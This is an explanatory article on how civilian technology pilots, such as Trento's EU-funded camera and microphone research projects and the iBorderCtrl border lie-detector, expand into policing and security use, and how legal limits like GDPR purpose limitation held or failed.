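# Civilian pilot deployments and their expansion into policing and security use

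## How a civilian pilot can become a security tool

San Diego put sensors on its streetlights to study traffic and parking, and the city's police later used the cameras in them to investigate crimes. Police, border and defence agencies have also turned to road-charging cameras, health apps, research software and commercial databases that began in civilian use. In some cases a law or a court stopped the move, and in others the limits people had relied on failed.

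A pilot is a deployment that its sponsors present as limited in place, time or purpose, with a decision on wider use to follow. Scope expansion is the use of a system, or of its data, for a purpose, user group or place outside those first announced. Security use is use by police, border, intelligence or defence bodies. Scope can expand without security use, as when traffic sensors spread to a second district. A police request for one night's video is security use even if nothing about the sensors has changed. Scope expansion is not always sinister. *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* gives the example of the driving licence, which governments introduced for road safety and which gradually became a general identity document. According to the same paper, the worry is usually about movement from a setting of care to one of control.

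### Creep and open decision

The literature usually calls scope expansion "function creep". In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term as a criticism, but nobody had written a paper on the concept. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. A change is transformative if it alters the kind of thing the system does, so it may be function creep when a traffic camera starts to pick out suspects, but not when it simply counts twice as many cars. The change is imperceptible in that it looks like more of the same, and contestable because people who noticed it would have grounds to dispute it.

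Koops distinguishes creep from innovation by this missing argument. A new function causes concern partly for its own sake and partly because those responsible do not acknowledge that it needs discussion. A city council that debates police access to its sensors, hears the objections and votes in favour has expanded the system's scope openly, though perhaps unwisely. To call a change "creep" is therefore partly to judge how it came about. "Scope expansion" implies no such judgement, so it is the better term when it is still disputed who decided what.

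Many real cases fall between the two. Prescription monitoring databases in the United States began as a healthcare tool for prescribers. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* recounts, they then gained national connections between pharmacy boards, state laws explicitly opened them to law enforcement, and investigators in many jurisdictions now use them in criminal cases. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) takes Koops to mean expansion without an explicit decision. That fits the prescription databases only if their history is taken as a whole, because legislatures decided on individual steps.

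In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz rejects the idea of "creep" altogether, arguing that face recognition and similar systems are built for repurposing and that the term treats the normal case as an accident. In one of the essay's examples, the possibility of a security use was enough to put people at risk, even without any new use of data. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, although the programme said that Palantir had no access to its database of aid recipients. Kornweitz is persuasive about the technology, because a camera records whatever passes and its design does little to confine the recording to traffic studies. But if we should expect reuse, limits imposed from outside the system matter more, and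 so does finding out which of them work.

Scholars also disagree about what drives the process. *Reassembling surveillance creep*, by Bøge and Lauritsen, contrasts a determinist view, in which surveillance technology spreads by its own logic, with Dahl and Sætnan's view that creep happens because users are creative. Either could be true of a given case, and deciding between them requires details that much of the literature warning about creep lacks. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing on the COVID-19 pandemic, found that discussions of creep were largely speculative and relied on analogies with responses to earlier emergencies, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

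### What carries over: data, infrastructure and norms

Data from a civilian pilot are easy to reuse for policing because they have already been collected. A police force needs equipment, staff, a budget and legal authority to set up its own surveillance of a street, but it can obtain a recording the transport department already holds by requesting it and having somebody export the file. The recording can also cover days when nobody was under suspicion, which newly installed surveillance cannot do. A retention period chosen to suit traffic engineers therefore also determines how far back detectives can look. In the prescription databases, only the permission to read the records changed.

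European human rights law treats storing a record about someone as an intrusion in itself. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on SAPIENT, an EU-funded project about surveillance technology, cites three European Court of Human Rights judgments from 1987 to 2000 to support the point that gathering information interferes with private life even if no one later uses it.

A pilot's infrastructure can pass to another user even after the operator has deleted every record. A camera on a pole needs electricity, a network link, permission to occupy the site and a maintenance contract, and the pilot has already paid for all of them. Adding a new function may then take only a software update or one more sensor. According to CORDIS, the same is true of drones, which are no use for surveillance until someone attaches a camera or other device. An agency that can buy through a city's existing contract may also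 avoid a new tender, which would have alerted outsiders to the plan.

The cost of software used to limit this kind of expansion. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that only organisations with money and a clearly defined problem could justify building a narrow AI tool. A general-purpose model has no such limit, because its users can apply it to any task they can describe in ordinary language.

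A pilot changes norms because later proposals are compared with the cameras already on the street instead of with having no cameras, so a slightly more capable system looks like a small step. The pilot also sets a precedent, leaving officials with working rules, a familiar supplier and perhaps a statute they can amend instead of drafting a new one. The SAPIENT researchers wrote of surveillance "banalised" by routine use, with little thought for necessity or proportionality.

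This is the hardest of the three routes to prove, because a shift in what people will tolerate leaves no record comparable to a log of police searches or an invoice for a new sensor. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance, some people were appalled and others thought the spying necessary, and the SAPIENT researchers concluded that nobody could take either public acceptance or public rejection for granted. They also suspected that many citizens had put up with what they could not change.

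### The ordinary rule on purpose, and the way around it

Purpose limitation bars a body that holds data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. The rule covers only data, so it does not prevent a police force from taking over a pilot's pole or citing the pilot as a precedent. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, so American cases depend more on contracts, city ordinances and state statutes.

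In the European Union, the rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, must collect the data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and must not later process them in a way incompatible with those purposes. A new purpose can differ from the original one if the two are compatible.

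Article 6(4) lists what the controller has to take into account when it judges compatibility:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, with particular attention to sensitive categories and criminal records;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

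Suppose a city films a junction to time its traffic lights, and detectives want the video to identify a robber. The two purposes are only weakly linked. Passers-by had no real chance to refuse being filmed, and people who appear in the video could face prison. Pseudonymisation would protect them but would also make the video useless to the detectives. The reuse looks incompatible with the original purpose on these factors.

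The city may never have to apply the test, however. Article 6(4) does not require it if the new purpose is based on consent, or on an EU or national law that is a necessary and proportionate way to safeguard the objectives in Article 23(1). These include national security, defence, public security, and the investigation and prosecution of crime. Article 23 allows legislatures to restrict certain rights and duties under the regulation to safeguard these objectives. The corresponding recital, reproduced in Convert's *Recital 19 GDPR Application of Directive (EU) 2016/680*, gives anti-money-laundering work and forensic laboratories as examples. Under Article 6(3), a law that requires a body to process data may also specify who can receive the data and for what purposes.

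Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, lists three conditions for processing personal data for a new purpose. The original processing must have been lawful, the new processing needs its own legal ground, and the new purpose must either be compatible with the original one or fall under an exception. A code of criminal procedure that empowers prosecutors to demand evidence can provide both the legal ground and the exception, if it is necessary and proportionate.

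Controllers can also give data to the police without a demand, though in narrower circumstances. Under Recital 50, in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, a controller has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes or threats to public security and passing on the relevant data, in individual cases or in several cases about the same act. The recital excludes data under a binding duty of secrecy. Companies can use this more readily than cities, because Article 6(1) does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks.

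Once the police process the data for their own work, the Law Enforcement Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) applies. Article 4 repeats the principle of purpose limitation but allows the same authority or another one to use data for a different policing purpose if EU or national law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. The directive does not include the GDPR's list of compatibility factors for this decision, but it requires the national law to specify the objectives of the processing, the data and the purposes. It allows the use of biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary. Under Article 9, data that the police collected may be used for purposes other than policing only if a law authorises it. National security and defence activities largely fall outside EU law, and therefore outside both the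 GDPR and the directive.

A traffic video can therefore end up in a criminal file without anyone breaking the rule of purpose limitation. The city collected it lawfully, a prosecutor demanded it under a general power, the city complied, and the police kept it under the directive. Kornweitz makes the same complaint in political terms, arguing that the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies allow them to override purpose limitation in the name of security.

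The compatibility rule may also become looser for research, which is how many pilots begin. The GDPR already treats further processing for scientific research, under safeguards, as not incompatible with the original purpose. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would declare it compatible regardless of the conditions in Article 6(4) (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that this weakens purpose limitation, especially because the proposal also widens the definition of research towards commercial AI development. A compromise text discussed in the Council of the EU in April 2026 tied research to criteria such as independence and public benefit, but also dropped the separate compatibility test. These changes would matter when a research pilot reuses civilian data to develop a tool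 that also suits security work. They would not give the police new access. The amendments are not yet law. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported on 22 October 2026 that member states had agreed their position, but that negotiations had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own.

### Limits that go further

A statutory bar is a law that names a secondary use, such as police access, and forbids it even where other laws would allow it. The German truck toll statute, which reserves toll data for toll purposes, is an example. Prosecutors keep their general power to demand evidence, but it does not cover these data, so they have no legal basis for requesting them and the operator has no duty to provide them. The official who receives a request also doesn't have to judge whether disclosure is proportionate while under pressure from a detective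 with an urgent case.

A legislature can amend what it has enacted. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines a Chinese scheme for tracing who is behind an AI agent, argues more generally that legal gates help only while the permitted grounds for access stay narrow, and that no technical protocol can keep them narrow. Where no law bars a new use, courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes that judges compare the new use with the original legal basis, look for statutory authority, and examine access, retention, oversight and the effect on rights. Under that test, a reuse that materially changes people's exposure without explicit authority would be legally suspect. The ordinary European rule is more permissive, because a general power to demand evidence can supply the missing authority.

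A sunset clause ends a legal power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must therefore win a vote to keep the power, instead of opponents having to win one to end it. But the clause does not remove the cameras, and by the time of the vote, the installed equipment and the habit of using it both make renewal more likely.

An audit uses logs or inspection to check whether people followed a system's rules. It depends on honest and complete records, and it usually finds misuse after it has happened. An evaluation examines whether a pilot worked and what it cost. People can easily offer one in place of the other, but a system that passes every audit can still be useless, and officers can routinely break the rules of a system that helps solve crimes.

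### Five outcomes

Five grades describe what became of a limit once a system was running.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Held | The limit came under real pressure and stopped or reversed the barred use. It is still in force, or it lasted until the operator deleted the data. |
| Held only after a breach | The barred use took place, and the limit took effect only once outsiders had exposed the breach or lawmakers had tightened the rule. |
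| Loosened by law | A legislature or other competent authority widened the permitted uses, or extended a power that was due to end. |
| Bypassed | The limit stayed on the books while the security use went ahead through a route that it did not cover, or in disregard of it. |
| Never tested | Nobody is known to have made a serious attempt at the barred use. |

Each limit is graded separately, because a single system may have a retention period that held and an access rule that did not. A grade can change when a court rules or a parliament votes. "Never tested" is distinct from "held" because, if no police force has wanted the data, the record can't show whether a ban on police access is strong or worthless.

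## Trento: city cameras and microphones in EU research projects

The GDPR's favourable treatment of research was tested in Trento, a city in northern Italy that let researchers use its security cameras to develop threat-detection software. On 11 January 2024 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ruled that the city had broken the law in two EU-funded projects, MARVEL and PROTECTOR. Trento had installed the cameras for urban security, and the footage then went into research that aimed to produce tools to help the police. More usually, police gain access to cameras that were installed to monitor traffic.

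### Three projects on one camera network

MARVEL ran from January 2021 to December 2023 with almost €6 million from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. FORTH, a Greek research foundation, coordinated 17 partners, including universities, technology companies, the city and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento. The city's budget was €210,000, according to the Comune di Trento's project page, *MARVEL*, and FBK's was €377,500. The city took part through its local police and its innovation department, although no police force was listed as a partner in its own right.

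The software was supposed to recognise gatherings, fights, drug dealing, road accidents and congestion, and to alert the local police in real time. FBK's *L’intelligenza artificiale a servizio della sicurezza urbana* (2023), which reproduces a city press release, adds vandalism, screams and bangs. Another FBK article for the public, *Immagini e privacy dei cittadini nella Smart City*, introduced MARVEL with a milder example, cameras that help a city decide whether to pedestrianise a street or build a car park. Both descriptions match a June 2023 MARVEL report, which lists four uses in Trento: monitoring crowded areas, monitoring parking, analysing a specific area, and "Detecting Criminal and Anti-Social Behaviours". The first prototype covered crowds and parking, and crime detection followed in the second.

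PROTECTOR was a security project from the start. It ran from March 2021 to April 2023 with €1.8 million from the EU's Internal Security Fund, and Saher, an Estonian security consultancy, coordinated it. According to *Italy*, a news report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the project combined surveillance video with hate speech from social media to identify threats to places of worship. Its software searched text for negative emotions and video for objects and unusual movements. The partners chose test sites in Antwerp, Sofia and Trento. In Trento, the sites included four squares and the monumental cemetery, and the social media posts came from Twitter and YouTube.

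A third project, PRECRISIS, began on 1 May 2023, the day after PROTECTOR's trial ended. The city described it as an evolution of PROTECTOR that would look for weak points in public spaces and simulate attacks on them. FBK's *Trento awarded for smart video surveillance* (2022) reports that PROTECTOR had continued an older pilot called eSecurity. FBK published the article because the city had won a prize for its intelligent video surveillance, in the category "Services to citizens".

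### From the street to the training data

MARVEL took its video from the city's working surveillance network. It used cameras and microphones at five sites: Piazza Dante, Piazza Duomo, Piazza Fiera, Piazza Santa Maria Maggiore and the Zuffo car park. The city's project page referred to microphones that were already in place, but Statewatch reports that six recording devices were installed for the project in February 2023.

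*E2F2C Privacy preservation mechanisms* (Brutti, 2022), a technical report for the project, describes a data processing agreement under which the raw recordings went only to FBK, which could open them on dedicated machines. FBK's software then disguised the people in the recordings, running as close to the camera or microphone as possible. The other partners could have only the disguised version and were not allowed to use it to profile citizens.

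The software blurred faces in the video or replaced them with artificial ones, and it hid number plates. In the audio, a detector found the speech and a filter altered the voice. The researchers planned to replace this filter with voice conversion, in which a neural network renders the same speech in a different voice. In PROTECTOR, where the data included text, anonymisation also meant removing user names and web links from the posts.

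Cutting out all speech would have protected people better, but it would also have removed part of the sound that the software was being trained to interpret. The project aimed to improve voice anonymisation by at least 10 per cent. Brutti's report measures that improvement by how much of the acoustic scene survives compared with deleting the speech, so the project met its target by keeping more of the recording. The researchers also ran crowd-counting software on disguised video footage of Piazza Fiera and took the results as confirmation that the method removed identities while preserving enough content for analysis.

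The Garante disagreed that people's identities were protected, finding that clothing and body shape could still give away a person with a blurred face (Asokan, 2024, *Italian Data Regulator Slams EU-Funded AI Projects*). It also objected that the researchers had neither replaced the speakers' voices nor changed the meaning of what they said. A colleague can recognise somebody who crosses Piazza Duomo at eight every morning in the same yellow coat, even if the face is blurred. A speaker whose voice is disguised can still mention a surname, a doctor's appointment or an employer. Removing the user name from a post is also weak protection, because anyone who pastes the text into a search engine may find the author.

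This finding undermined the legal design of the project. Brutti's report correctly notes that the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. The partners could therefore share and analyse the recordings without a legal justification under the GDPR only if the anonymisation worked. Otherwise, every later step used personal data and needed its own justification. Even with perfect anonymisation, the GDPR would still have applied to the first steps, because the city had to record identifiable people before FBK could anonymise the recordings.

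On 10 April 2025 the authority applied the same standard to a project with no security purpose, fining AMAT, a company owned by the city of Milan, €9,000 over cameras that used AI to monitor traffic, including pedestrians and cyclists. DLA Piper's *Italy personal data anonymization and the risk of the DPO* (2025) summarises the rule that blurring faces and plates is not enough to anonymise footage if someone could still identify a person by combining the images with other reasonably available information.

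It is less clear how much the Trento recordings shaped the finished software. The city's page said that some of the data would train the algorithms, and *Verso una città smart e dispotica* (Caso 2024), a legal commentary on the decision, describes training as the purpose of the whole exercise. Asokan reports that both systems were trained on public datasets. These accounts are compatible if the developers began with public data and then adjusted the software with local recordings, but none gives the proportions.

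### What the police received

MARVEL was meant to send its alerts to Trento's local police. An alert might report a scream or a fight in a particular square, and officers would decide how to respond. Brutti's report describes this as support for the local authorities rather than an automatic security system. That distinction is fair in that the software did not send out patrols, but an officer who acts on an alert is still using the system for policing.

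Caso writes that PROTECTOR shared data with the Antwerp police and the Bulgarian interior ministry, and Asokan names the same two bodies along with Trento's local police. Neither specifies whether the recipients got video, social media posts or only the results of an analysis, or whether anyone used the material in an investigation. Video of people entering a church would expose them far more than a count of hostile comments would. The city's press release also mentions five police forces that took part in PROTECTOR, from Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Sweden, but their participation does not establish that they received anything from Trento.

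### The decision of 11 January 2024

The Garante opened its investigation after press reports that Trento was testing three AI systems. It also learned of the Milan cameras from a newspaper article (Garante Privacy, 2025). Neither city's own procedures brought the project to the regulator's attention.

Trento's main difficulty was finding a legal basis for the new processing, which it needed even if research counted as a compatible purpose. Passers-by had not consented, and the city, as a public authority, could not rely on legitimate interests. The remaining ground was a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in law. According to Statewatch, the data protection authority found that scientific research was not one of the city's institutional purposes, and that the legal framework the city relied on could not justify such processing, given its possible effects on people's rights.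 A university might have satisfied the authority on the first point, but it would still have needed a legal framework that could justify the processing.

The problem was more serious because, as Caso explains, the recordings and posts could concern crimes and religious beliefs, for which data protection law has stricter rules. A camera near a place of worship shows who goes in, and a microphone in a square where people deal drugs may record evidence of an offence.

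The authority also found that the city had told people too little about the processing, since neither the street signs nor the website gave passers-by the details. Statewatch notes that the information did not make clear that the project might use recorded conversations. The city had assured residents in a press release that no one could use the recordings to listen to conversations.

The city had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area. MARVEL had formal oversight from an EU ethics evaluation, which told the partners to concentrate on anonymisation, and from the city's data protection officer, who had set restrictions on the data. An impact assessment would have required the city to ask whether it needed to record the squares at all, and what would happen if the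 anonymisation failed. Asokan quotes the authority as finding that the inadequacy of the anonymisation techniques "was well known to the municipality", which nonetheless rated the risk of identification as low.

The authority still accepted that the city had acted in good faith, which kept the fine to €50,000, or €25,000 if the city paid within 30 days. The lower amount was about an eighth of the city's MARVEL budget. The authority also banned further processing of the personal data collected in the two projects, ordered the city to delete the data, and published the decision. Rappler reported that Trento was the first local administration in Italy that the authority had sanctioned over data from AI tools.

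PRECRISIS avoided sanction because it had not processed any data and its AI component had not yet been built. The GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data, so a plan to build a surveillance tool does not breach it until somebody collects or uses such data. The project could continue to its scheduled end on 30 April 2025, but the decision had made clear what it would have to change.

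### The city's defence and later projects

Before the ruling, the city and FBK had argued that the system did not recognise faces, that the software made voices unidentifiable, and that the project respected privacy law. After the ruling, the mayor made a more political argument in an interview with *La Repubblica*, which Caso quotes. The mayor said that cities could either develop such tools themselves or fall behind and have to use tools that others might have designed with less care.

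This argument has some merit, because a city that only buys finished products has little say in how they work, and a public research institute has less reason than a vendor to hide their faults. But the authority had just found serious failings in the care that Trento took. Caso also questions whether building and buying are the only choices, and asks what scientific basis there is for software that is said to detect danger in a crowd. Without good evidence that the software works, a city might reasonably decide not to build or buy it.

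On 24 January 2024 the city said that it would consider in the following days whether to challenge the decision in court. The outcome is unclear. In Comune di Trento's *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025), a written question dated 5 November 2025, two city councillors asked whether the administration had deleted the recordings and posts, what it had reported to the authority, and which budget line had covered the fine. They mentioned no appeal and assumed that the city had paid, which is weak evidence that the decision stood. Their question also means that, almost two years after the order, they did not know whether the administration had deleted the material.

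The city had meanwhile begun to revise its rules, and in September 2025 a council committee examined a proposed new regulation on personal data (minutes, Comune di Trento, 2025). Its newer digital projects differ from the earlier ones. In June 2026, for example, it started a trial of Argo, an offline assistant for searching human resources documents (Giuffrida, 2026).

The city's Smart control room is a larger undertaking. It collects data on traffic, public transport and parking from almost 2,700 monitored objects a day, most of them in real time. *Trento guidata dai dati* (Scapin, 2026), a city press release of 23 November, announced that the control room was expanding from mobility into energy, housing and public works. This widens its scope without adding a security use. Still, a platform that combines data from across a municipality would be useful to the police, so its access rules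 deserve attention now, before anyone asks for an exception.

### What the order could not reach

On the grades set out earlier, the GDPR's requirement of a legal basis held only after a breach. The authority's intervention ended the city's use of the data, and according to Asokan the city had stopped recording video and audio for the projects before the authority decided on the fine. But PROTECTOR had finished more than eight months before the decision, and MARVEL had reached its planned end in December 2023, so the intervention did not prevent the experiment.

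A deletion order does not remove what researchers have already learned, which is much of the value of a research project. If local footage helped to train a model, deleting the footage does not change the model, and none of the accounts of the decision mentions an order to destroy or retrain one. The anonymisation methods are public, as is Brutti's report, which includes images of Piazza Fiera disguised with techniques that the authority later judged inadequate. Other partners were also entitled to receive anonymised recordings, and an order addressed to the city does not by itself delete any copies they hold.

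The city and FBK also continued to work together. By 2023 they had experience of running a joint surveillance project, and PRECRISIS gave them EU funding for another. The cameras stayed in place because the authority had objected only to their use in research. A future project could build on the partnership, the experience and the cameras, but the city would first have to find a law that allowed it.

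## iBorderCtrl and the EU's security research programme

The iBorderCtrl consortium included the Hungarian police, the Polish Border Guard and the Latvian State Border Guard, whereas MARVEL, one of the Trento projects, had no police force as a partner in its own right. The same EU research programme funded both projects, and iBorderCtrl ran from September 2016 to August 2019. According to *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, the EU paid the project's full cost of €4.5 million. iBorderCtrl was meant for security use from the start, so function creep in the usual sense was not the issue. The open questions were whether the research prototype would become working border equipment, and what could prevent that if the prototype was bad.

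### The interview and the score

The project aimed to move part of the border check to the traveller's home. A visitor from outside the EU would upload a passport, a visa and travel details, then answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. The system would combine the result with other information to produce a risk score and issue a QR code. At the border, a guard with a portable unit would scan the code, see the score, and check the traveller's fingerprints, face and palm veins. Travellers with low scores would get a shorter check than the others. The deception detector was one of several modules, and the guard still decided who could enter.

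Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University built the detector on Silent Talker, a system they had already patented. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works. Small neural networks first find objects such as the head and each eye in a video frame. Others determine the state of each object, for example whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The software summarises the changes over a short period in 38 numbers covering the eyes, the face, the angle of the face and a few other features. A final network converts these numbers into a value between −1 and +1. Values near one end count as truthful, those near the other count as deceptive, and those in the middle are left unclassified. The software then scores each answer and the interview as a whole.

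The developers accepted psychologists' standard objection that no single gesture reveals a lie. They let the network find combinations of many tiny movements instead, without any theory of why those combinations should accompany a lie. This keeps mistaken theories about body language out of the system, but it also means that nobody can say what the network has learned. James O'Shea, one of the developers, admitted that they "don't know how it works".

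### What the accuracy figures rest on

The published test used 32 volunteers, or 30 according to the abstract of the developers' paper. The truthful group gave their real identities and packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items. The deceptive group learned false identities and short life histories, and packed something forbidden, such as soap powder that stood for drugs. Each volunteer then answered 13 questions, including "What is your family name?" and "What is in your case?". The avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, although the finished version was supposed to move and adjust its manner to the traveller.

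*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) reanalysed the results. The developers had trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times with different pairs. In a second test, the same people appeared in both the training and the test data.

| | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| New people, average accuracy | 75.6% | 73.7% |
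| New people, lowest and highest | 38% to 100% | 10% to 100% |
| People already in the training data, average accuracy | 95.2% | 95.5% |

The network's accuracy on new people varied widely around the averages. It was right about some liars every time and about one only 10 per cent of the time. With nine deceptive people and a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for their average runs from about 47 per cent to 100 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from chance. The figure for truthful people is somewhat more certain, but it also comes from nine people.

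The 95 per cent figure is an even weaker guide to performance at the border, because guards would use the system on people who were not in its training data. A network can score well on the people it was trained on by learning how each of them looks and moves, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik conclude that this one probably did. The video produced 86,586 data points, but those from one person closely resemble each other. They therefore argue that the effective sample is closer to the 30 people in the training set, fewer than the network's 38 input features. Twenty-two of the 32 volunteers were men and 22 were white Europeans, so the test shows even less about how the system would treat women and people from other backgrounds.

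One of their technical criticisms is weaker. They point out that researchers usually film micro-expressions, which can last a twenty-fifth of a second, at about 200 frames per second, while iBorderCtrl used 30. The developers say that their system looks for "microgestures", such as an eye half closing, and does not depend on micro-expressions. The lower frame rate may be adequate for microgestures, but the developers would still need to show that these are related to lying.

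Even if the averages were exactly right, they would not justify screening every traveller, since most travellers tell the truth. Suppose that 5 per cent lie. The system catches 73.66 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 24.45 per cent of honest people. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged traveller is lying is then

P(lie | flag) = (0.7366 × 0.05) / (0.7366 × 0.05 + 0.2445 × 0.95) ≈ 0.137.

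If 50 of 1,000 travellers lied, the system would flag about 37 of them along with 232 honest people, so 86 per cent of its alarms would be false. Of the travellers it cleared, 98 per cent would be truthful, only slightly more than the 95 per cent of all travellers who were truthful. If only 1 per cent of travellers lied, 97 per cent of alarms would be false.

A filter that sends more than a quarter of all travellers for extra questioning and misses a quarter of the liars is a poor one. The project's defenders could reply that a crude first filter can still save time and that a flag leads only to more questions from a human guard, but a flag also gives the guard a reason to distrust somebody who has done nothing wrong. The volunteers were also acting in a laboratory with nothing at stake. A frightened but honest traveller may look quite different from a relaxed volunteer telling the truth,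 and the experiment could not test this.

O'Shea and colleagues called their results "promising" and described the work as initial, which is fair for a first experiment. But the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, found no sign that anyone had tested the system on larger, independent samples before the EU paid to try it at borders. Trials then took place in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. According to the project's public summary, they validated the basic concept and produced promising results for individual modules, but the detailed results remain unpublished. A reporter tried the system for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) and got a false positive. One case proves little, but the developers' own figures imply that about one in four honest people would get the same result.

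### Breyer's suit for the documents

Patrick Breyer, a German lawyer and Pirate Party politician, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for the project's files before he entered the European Parliament in 2019. The agency, which manages such grants for the European Commission, refused most of the request, and Breyer sued. *Border Labs* (Akkerman, 2026), a critical study of universities and border control for the Transnational Institute, reports that a Commission lawyer argued that research funding needs no democratic oversight and that releasing the files would damage the partners' business and reputation.

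The General Court ruled partly in Breyer's favour in case T-158/19 on 15 December 2021. The agency could not withhold general legal and ethical assessments of technologies such as automated deception detection if they did not concern the project's own tools. It could withhold material specific to iBorderCtrl, because the partners had a commercial interest in their methods and know-how. The court accepted that the public has an interest in debating whether such technologies are desirable and should receive public money, but considered that the programme's rules on publishing results could serve that interest while the work was still research. Breyer appealed for wider access in case C-135/22 P, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023.

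Breyer eventually obtained and published about 45 documents, many of them heavily redacted. AlgorithmWatch later repeated the request and received seven more, also redacted. One of the newer releases describes the system's technical architecture almost in full, while the passages on ethics are largely illegible. Readers can see headings on stigmatisation, profiling and the ethical implications of false positives, but not the text beneath them. The agency's choice of redactions is odd given the commercial argument, because a competitor could learn more from the architecture than from a discussion of what happens to wrongly accused travellers.

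By relying on published results, the court also assumed that the results would come out. More than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still had no access to the documents on how the border trials ran and what the results were. The developers' conference paper covers only the laboratory test.

With the help of a computer expert, Breyer made readable a passage that the agency had blacked out in one document. It contained a plan to win over politicians, officials and the public. The consortium recognised that using some of its technologies, including deception detection, might require changes in the law. It proposed to approach national and European lawmakers, and worried that a controversial public debate could hamper the reforms it wanted. Companies are entitled to lobby, but this plan was part of a publicly funded research project, and the agency had hidden it from the public.

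### What ethics review can stop

iBorderCtrl had passed the EU's ethics procedure. Applicants for a grant begin with a self-assessment, in which they declare whether their work involves matters such as human participants, personal data or possible military use. Independent experts then screen the proposals that the Commission intends to fund. They can ask for a fuller assessment, or for conditions such as consent forms, data protection measures or an outside adviser, which then become part of the grant agreement. The Commission can order further checks during the project. It can reject a proposal that breaches ethical principles, and it can reduce or end a grant if the partners break their obligations.

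This gives reviewers real power over how researchers treat volunteers. They can insist that people know who is filming them and can withdraw. O'Shea and colleagues collected their data under an approved ethical process, and nothing suggests that the volunteers were harmed. But travellers at a real border cannot easily refuse an interview if they need to enter the country, so a review of the experiment does not settle whether it would be acceptable to use the finished tool on them.

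The review also stops being binding when the grant ends. A border agency that later buys a similar product is not a party to the grant agreement, and the reviewers have no say in the purchase. During the project, the reviewers get their information mainly from the applicants, who want the funding. In Trento, ethics reviewers asked for anonymisation, but the partners did not anonymise the data adequately.

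After iBorderCtrl ended, the consortium acknowledged that deception detection posed risks to fundamental rights, and that authorities could not introduce some of the project's technologies without a democratic decision to create a legal basis. That requirement is a stronger limit than the ethics review because it applies to anyone who wants to use the system. Nobody is known to have tried to deploy iBorderCtrl without such a basis, so the requirement counts as untested on the grades used here. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, with some exceptions, but not in migration control, where it treats lie detectors and similar tools as high-risk systems that must meet extra conditions.

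### What travelled after the grant

No border agency is known to have put iBorderCtrl into regular use. The Commission told Reuters in 2021 that it had not expected the project to deliver ready-made technology, but an internal project report described the work as led mainly by industry with the aim of "real products on the market". Both accounts may be accurate, since a funder can treat a project as an experiment while its partners hope to sell the result.

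The Manchester researchers formed a company, Silent Talker Ltd, to sell their detector, and promoted it in the press as more accurate than its rivals. The company was dissolved in 2022, and Akkerman infers that it had failed both commercially and scientifically. The reasons for its closure are uncertain, however, and the bad publicity around iBorderCtrl could have put off buyers as easily as the science did.

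Later projects drew on iBorderCtrl's ideas, even though the system itself did not spread as far. TRESSPASS, an EU project with about €8 million in funding, used some of its concepts in studying risk-based checks on passengers and luggage. One TRESSPASS module analysed facial expressions, gestures and posture in recorded interviews for signs of insincerity or nervousness. This is the clearest case of deception detection itself carrying over, although it passed into another research project and not into service. FLEXI-cross, another successor, planned to draw on iBorderCtrl's experience with procedures for cutting the time each traveller spends at the crossing, so a project that lists iBorderCtrl as an influence has not necessarily adopted its lie detector.

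European Dynamics, the technology company that led the consortium, presented the project's results at the Warsaw headquarters of Frontex, the EU's border agency. Other partners planned to show their modules at Frontex workshops. The presentation gave European Dynamics access to a potential customer, but there is no known Frontex contract for iBorderCtrl.

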